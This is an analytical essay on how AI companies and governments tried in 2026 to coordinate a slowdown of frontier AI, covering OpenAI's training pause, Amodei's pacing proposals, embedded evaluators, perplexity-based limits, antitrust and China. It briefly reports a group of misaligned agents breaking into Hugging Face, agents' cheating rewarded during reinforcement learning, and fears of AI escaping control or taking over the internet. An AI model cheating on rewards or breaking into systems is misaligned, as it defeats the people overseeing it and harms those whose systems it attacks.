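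Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes a wider pause, which OpenAI announced on 18 August. The company had stopped reinforcement learning on the latest models it planned to release. In this stage of training, a model practises tasks and earns rewards for success. OpenAI's largest planned run of this kind was still on hold at the end of the month. Smaller training runs and work on products for customers continued.

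OpenAI said the changes had come at great cost but gave no figure. Experts told Fortune that the computing power it used to investigate the attack probably cost between $4 million and $15 million, which is very little for a company like OpenAI. The delay to its research may have cost far more, but outsiders cannot estimate how much.

Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, welcomed the pause. In Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), she argues that pacing should mean taking enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, whether by choice or because companies have to, rather than a fixed delay. This definition is sensible, but it makes restraint harder for rivals to check. A two-week delay is easy to verify, but whether a company has taken enough time depends on what the standards are and who judges whether it has met them.

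These pauses are better evidence that a company will respond to its own accident than that it will respond to a danger it shares with rivals. OpenAI had a security hole, which any company would have selfish reasons to close before training a stronger model.

### Amodei's plan and the answer to it

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive joined the call for a slowdown. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build AI. The second was that the Hugging Face incident had shown what a group of misaligned agents would do. He worried that within 6 to 12 months, such a group might be able to take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

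He also explained why he had seen little sense in the 2023 calls for a pause. The models available then were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling dangerous ones, so nobody would have known how to use the extra time. Researchers can learn a lot from current models, and he thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

His plan had three steps:

1. Each company lets outside evaluators work inside it with access like an employee's.
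2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with help from governments where the law gets in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, with attention to how hard compliance is to verify.

Anthropic committed itself to the first step without waiting for anyone. The other two need partners.

Parekh (2026) reports in *AI*, a newsletter post, that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceX and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed the plan within hours. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells AI chips to all three companies, disagreed. Officials in Washington then called the plan a hoax.

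The three men gave up nothing by expressing support, and none of them had to name a date or a limit. But their support showed that the heads of four fierce competitors were willing to agree in public, which matters if each had been privately waiting for someone else to go first.

On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement between competitors. According to the Associated Press's report on the suit, Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work needn't wait for one. Ten months before the suit, Felstead (2025) had warned in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that fear of antitrust law might deter this kind of cooperation. Lawfare said the problem was most acute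 for an agreed pause.

Rivals in a stag hunt need to tell each other, as publicly as possible, that they will hold back if the others do. The suit makes such statements awkward for the companies, because a plaintiff's lawyer would want to quote them.

The White House had shifted its position somewhat by 29 September, when it issued an Accord on Super Intelligence. Amodei later wrote that the accord advocated steps like his embedded evaluators for the whole industry. The accord did not require these steps, so each company still had to decide whether to take them.

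### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic kept its September promise within five weeks. On 15 October it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six people from METR had employee-like access. Anthropic can't veto what they publish, though it can require narrow redactions. In mid-November OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had agreements with METR and three other organisations. Those evaluators also publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential material and ask them to delay publication.

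Deciding to admit resident evaluators was the most useful thing either company did for future cooperation. In June, Favaro and Clark had said that verification was missing, and a resident evaluator might notice a secret training run that satellites could not detect. The first company to let evaluators in takes a risk, since they may embarrass it while its rivals stay closed. OpenAI followed about a month after Anthropic's announcement.

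The evaluators still depend on the companies they evaluate for access. A company that invites them in can presumably ask them to leave, and no rival can send its own inspectors. METR's only leverage is publicity, whereas INPO's inspectors had the backing of the nuclear regulator.

### Two proposals on one day

The companies' most specific proposals came on 30 November. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, sketched a law with five parts, which would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. Parekh summarises them:

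- Companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using it internally, as well as before releasing it.
- The government or licensed testers would examine models and could block both release and internal training.
- Outside evaluators would work inside the companies.
- A company would have to wait before using a significantly stronger model to improve the next one.
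- Models that crossed certain capability thresholds would need matching improvements in safety before training or deployment could go ahead.

Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Amodei suggested a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days. Anthropic would try a 14-day version itself. During that time, it would use a new model for safety and security work, but not for research on making future models more capable.

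If every generation of models is needed to build the next, a 14-day wait allows at most 26 generations a year, and a wait of 60 to 90 days allows four to six. At today's speed, with months between major models, a 14-day wait has little effect. It would matter if AI began improving itself within days, which is when people would most want to slow it down. However, the rule doesn't limit how much each generation improves, and a company can keep doing research with its previous model while it waits.

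Anthropic also delayed the initial training of its next model from November until at least January, to improve its security and the model's alignment, and said it might extend the delay. It paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better safeguards against misuse. Dozens of technical staff had already moved from building models to safety and security work, and more than 100 others were following. Amodei said no incident had prompted these measures, which he described as experiments.

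Later that day, Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They argue that AI should give people more power, and that this is a reason both to keep building it and to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits would rise only as developers demonstrated sufficient safeguards. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

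In a short commentary, *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) read the essay as a fancy way of proposing no limits at all. That is a little harsh, because a limit that rises whenever safeguards improve would still slow a company whose safeguards had fallen behind, even though it doesn't cap how far AI can go. Whether it would do so in practice depends on who decides that the safeguards are sufficient.

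### Finding something to measure

Rivals can't agree on a limit unless they can measure how close each is to it. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had proposed a measure called perplexity earlier in November.

Pachocki wanted companies to adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and to promise not to cross each one until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Loss measures how well a language model predicts text, and a lower loss means better predictions. The model predicts text one piece at a time, giving every possible next piece a probability. If the piece that actually comes next gets a probability of one in ten on average (strictly, a geometric average), the model's perplexity is 10, as though it were choosing among ten equally likely options. The loss is the natural logarithm of the perplexity, which here is about 2.3.

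The measure is attractive because it is a single number and helps forecast how strong a model will be. It also picks up progress that a limit on computing power would miss, since companies keep finding ways to get more from the same chips.

Pachocki published OpenAI's own figures, which go back to GPT-3.5. In a passage quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he admits that they give competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands, but says that the urgency of shared safety measures outweighs this. He was right to hesitate, because in some of the race models, knowing a rival's strength makes a close race more dangerous.

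Anthropic replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published the company's own loss figures, "responding in kind", and offered to work on shared measures. Kaplan also listed three drawbacks of loss as the basis for a limit:

- It misses much of what makes a model capable, because it measures only the first stage of training, before reinforcement learning.
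- Companies could easily game it. A company near the limit could, for example, leave out training text that resembled the test text, and so score worse without building a much weaker model.
- It would push companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, which the limit wouldn't cover.

The last of these matters because a limit on loss alone could lead companies to shift effort into reinforcement learning. When OpenAI investigated the Hugging Face incident, it found that its agents' cheating had increased during that stage of training, and that the training had rewarded it.

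In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimated how much progress would continue despite the limit. Among openly available models with the same perplexity, scores on a broad index of capabilities rose 52% as fast as at the open frontier as a whole (margin of error 35% to 75%). If the same were true of the leading companies, a complete freeze on perplexity would at most roughly halve the speed of progress. A year's gains would take about 23 months (16 to 34 given the margin of error). Ivanov isn't sure that the result applies to closed models, especially once companies under a limit put all their effort into the other stages.

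Perplexity can't be the only measure, but it might be a good place to start because two competitors have already shown each other their numbers.

### What they held back and what they didn't

| | Held back | Carried on |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Two weeks of training on its latest models, its largest planned run, the release of Astra | Smaller training runs, customer products, GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in November |
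| Anthropic | At least six weeks of training on its next model, new general releases, 14 days' use of new models in capability research | Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in November, its share sale on 19 November |

OpenAI's delays may have been longer than the table shows. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that OpenAI also delayed training its most powerful models in September.

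Six weeks is a meaningful delay if, as Amodei says, the American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But the timing was convenient for Anthropic, which had just released its strongest public models and completed what the Associated Press called the biggest initial public offering ever. Its shares rose by about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. The rise may have had other causes, and investors may believe that a safer company is worth more, but a delay that shareholders welcome is a weak costly signal.

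Another reason to discount the pauses is that a company gives up less by holding back a model it can't safely sell. Axios reported on 24 November that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely (*Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*).

Moving more than 100 people out of the teams that build models is harder to dismiss, because skilled researchers are scarce and their old projects will suffer whether or not the move gets public attention.

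Neither company has yet had to hold back while a rival pulls ahead, which is the most important test. Anthropic could face a version of it in January, if its new model isn't safe enough and OpenAI has just released a better one. In August, Axios already expected market pressure to help determine how long such efforts would last.

### Why the companies moved

The Hugging Face incident can't explain Anthropic's June offer, which came more than a month before the agents broke in. Faster progress is the better explanation, and Amodei still listed it first in September. But progress was already fast in February, when Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause. Alarm about fast progress can make a company want a joint slowdown and also less willing to slow down alone.

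The incident explains OpenAI's new safeguards, which address the faults it exposed. Altman said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". It is less clear that the incident also explains the limits on superintelligence that OpenAI proposed four months later.

The effect of staff pressure is harder to judge. Several senior safety and ethics staff had left OpenAI by August. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic over safety, spoke at a protest outside its San Francisco office on the day its shares began trading. More than 100 people there called for a ban on recursive self-improvement. AI companies compete fiercely for researchers, which gives unhappy staff power. Amodei says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them. But Amodei signed the July statement, and Altman said that OpenAI had helped to shape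 its wording, so it wasn't a staff revolt.

Politics both encouraged and discouraged the companies' call for a slowdown. In early summer the Trump administration had forced Anthropic to suspend two models for several weeks and OpenAI to delay the full release of another. Such unpredictable restrictions gave companies a reason to ask for predictable ones. But in September their plan to slow down was ridiculed in Washington. By late November they had more reason to ask for rules, because Democrats had won both houses of Congress and will take control in January, as Parekh notes, and companies that expect a law would rather help write it.

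Seeing rivals agree seems to have mattered most for the small, matching steps. Anthropic let evaluators in, and then OpenAI did. OpenAI published its loss figures and linked them to Amodei's call for shared measures, and Kaplan said Anthropic published its own because OpenAI had. Jervis recommended small bargains of this kind. But neither company has said that it paused training because the other did, and their largest sacrifices so far have been separate decisions about their own models.

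### The charge of self-interest

The obvious objection is that the companies are seeking regulatory capture, in which companies bend regulation to serve themselves. David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of using fear to pursue it. Critics repeated the charge against the July statement. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) lists it along with charges of virtue signalling and naivety about China, and the objection that it is odd to ask Washington to stop work the industry could stop itself.

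The timing of Anthropic's June call for a pause invited suspicion because the company submitted confidential plans for a share sale in the same week, shortly after investors had valued it at $965 billion. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) also drew attention to the timing. When a company warns that its product may soon be powerful enough to escape human control, it is also advertising the product.

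Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) makes a better argument because it doesn't require Amodei to be insincere. Karpf agrees that commercial pressure makes the dangers worse, but he objects to letting the industry police itself, particularly under the guidance of the company that was ahead. An agreed slowdown tends to preserve the companies' current ranking. Amodei himself wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage", which offers little to companies that are behind.

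Amodei's November proposals partly answer the charge of self-interest. They would let government testers block his own company's models, and they would exempt smaller companies. They aren't self-policing, and they don't look much like the usual regulatory capture, in which large firms support rules that only they can afford. They might still protect Anthropic from a company just behind it that is about to reach the threshold. His proposal for tighter export controls on China would also hold back foreign competitors. A policy can serve Anthropic's interests and still be right, so the charge is a reason for someone else to write the details but only a weak reason to reject the idea.

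In June, the AI researcher Jeremy Howard proposed a test of whether AI companies sincerely want a slowdown, in a post that Willison (2026) reproduces. Under his proposal, the company with the strongest model should agree not to use it for frontier research and should give everyone else access to it. Howard claimed that the frontier would then stand still by definition, which isn't quite right, since another company could use the model to overtake the leader. But the test does distinguish a wish to slow down from a wish to stay ahead. Howard, who doesn't want a slowdown at all, pointed out that Anthropic was doing the opposite of what he proposed. Anthropic's 14-day wait meets the first condition for two weeks at a time.

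Critics are partly right that AI companies could stop on their own. Before August, the companies spoke as though none of them could slow down alone. Then OpenAI did so for weeks and Anthropic followed, and neither collapsed. Companies can evidently withstand short delays, but this doesn't show that they could withstand a year-long one.

### The missing limit, the missing referee and China

The proposals became more specific between June and November, but none of them is ready to use.

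| Proposal | What would slow progress | Who would check |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, June | A joint pause, on terms to be agreed | Verification systems that nobody has built |
| Employees, July | Tools for pacing, to be developed | An international effort with US support |
| Amodei, September | Common standards and limits on the rate of progress | Embedded evaluators and governments |
| OpenAI, November | Rising capability limits, each tied to safeguards | Each company, in Pachocki's version |
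| Amodei, November | A wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days, and capability thresholds | Government or licensed testers |

Somebody still has to choose the numbers and decide when a model is "significantly" stronger than the last one, which the companies have just shown is hard to measure. Only Amodei's November outline gives someone the power to stop a company against its will, and it needs a law. In early December, the newsletter Transformer counted three major proposals in Congress to regulate frontier AI, none of which had passed.

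China is the largest gap, because limits that American companies adopt for themselves don't bind Chinese ones. Ilya Sutskever, who runs Safe Superintelligence, signed the July statement and commented that pacing works only if it is international. Amodei wants both talks with China and strict export controls on chips. He rejects a complete halt partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

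He puts the American lead over China at rarely more than 6 to 12 months. If Chinese developers kept up their present speed, American companies could delay dangerous capabilities by about that long before losing the lead. He hopes to gain a year or two, so the plan needs either Chinese restraint or export controls that slow China down. Beijing wants those controls loosened, so pursuing one makes the other harder to get.
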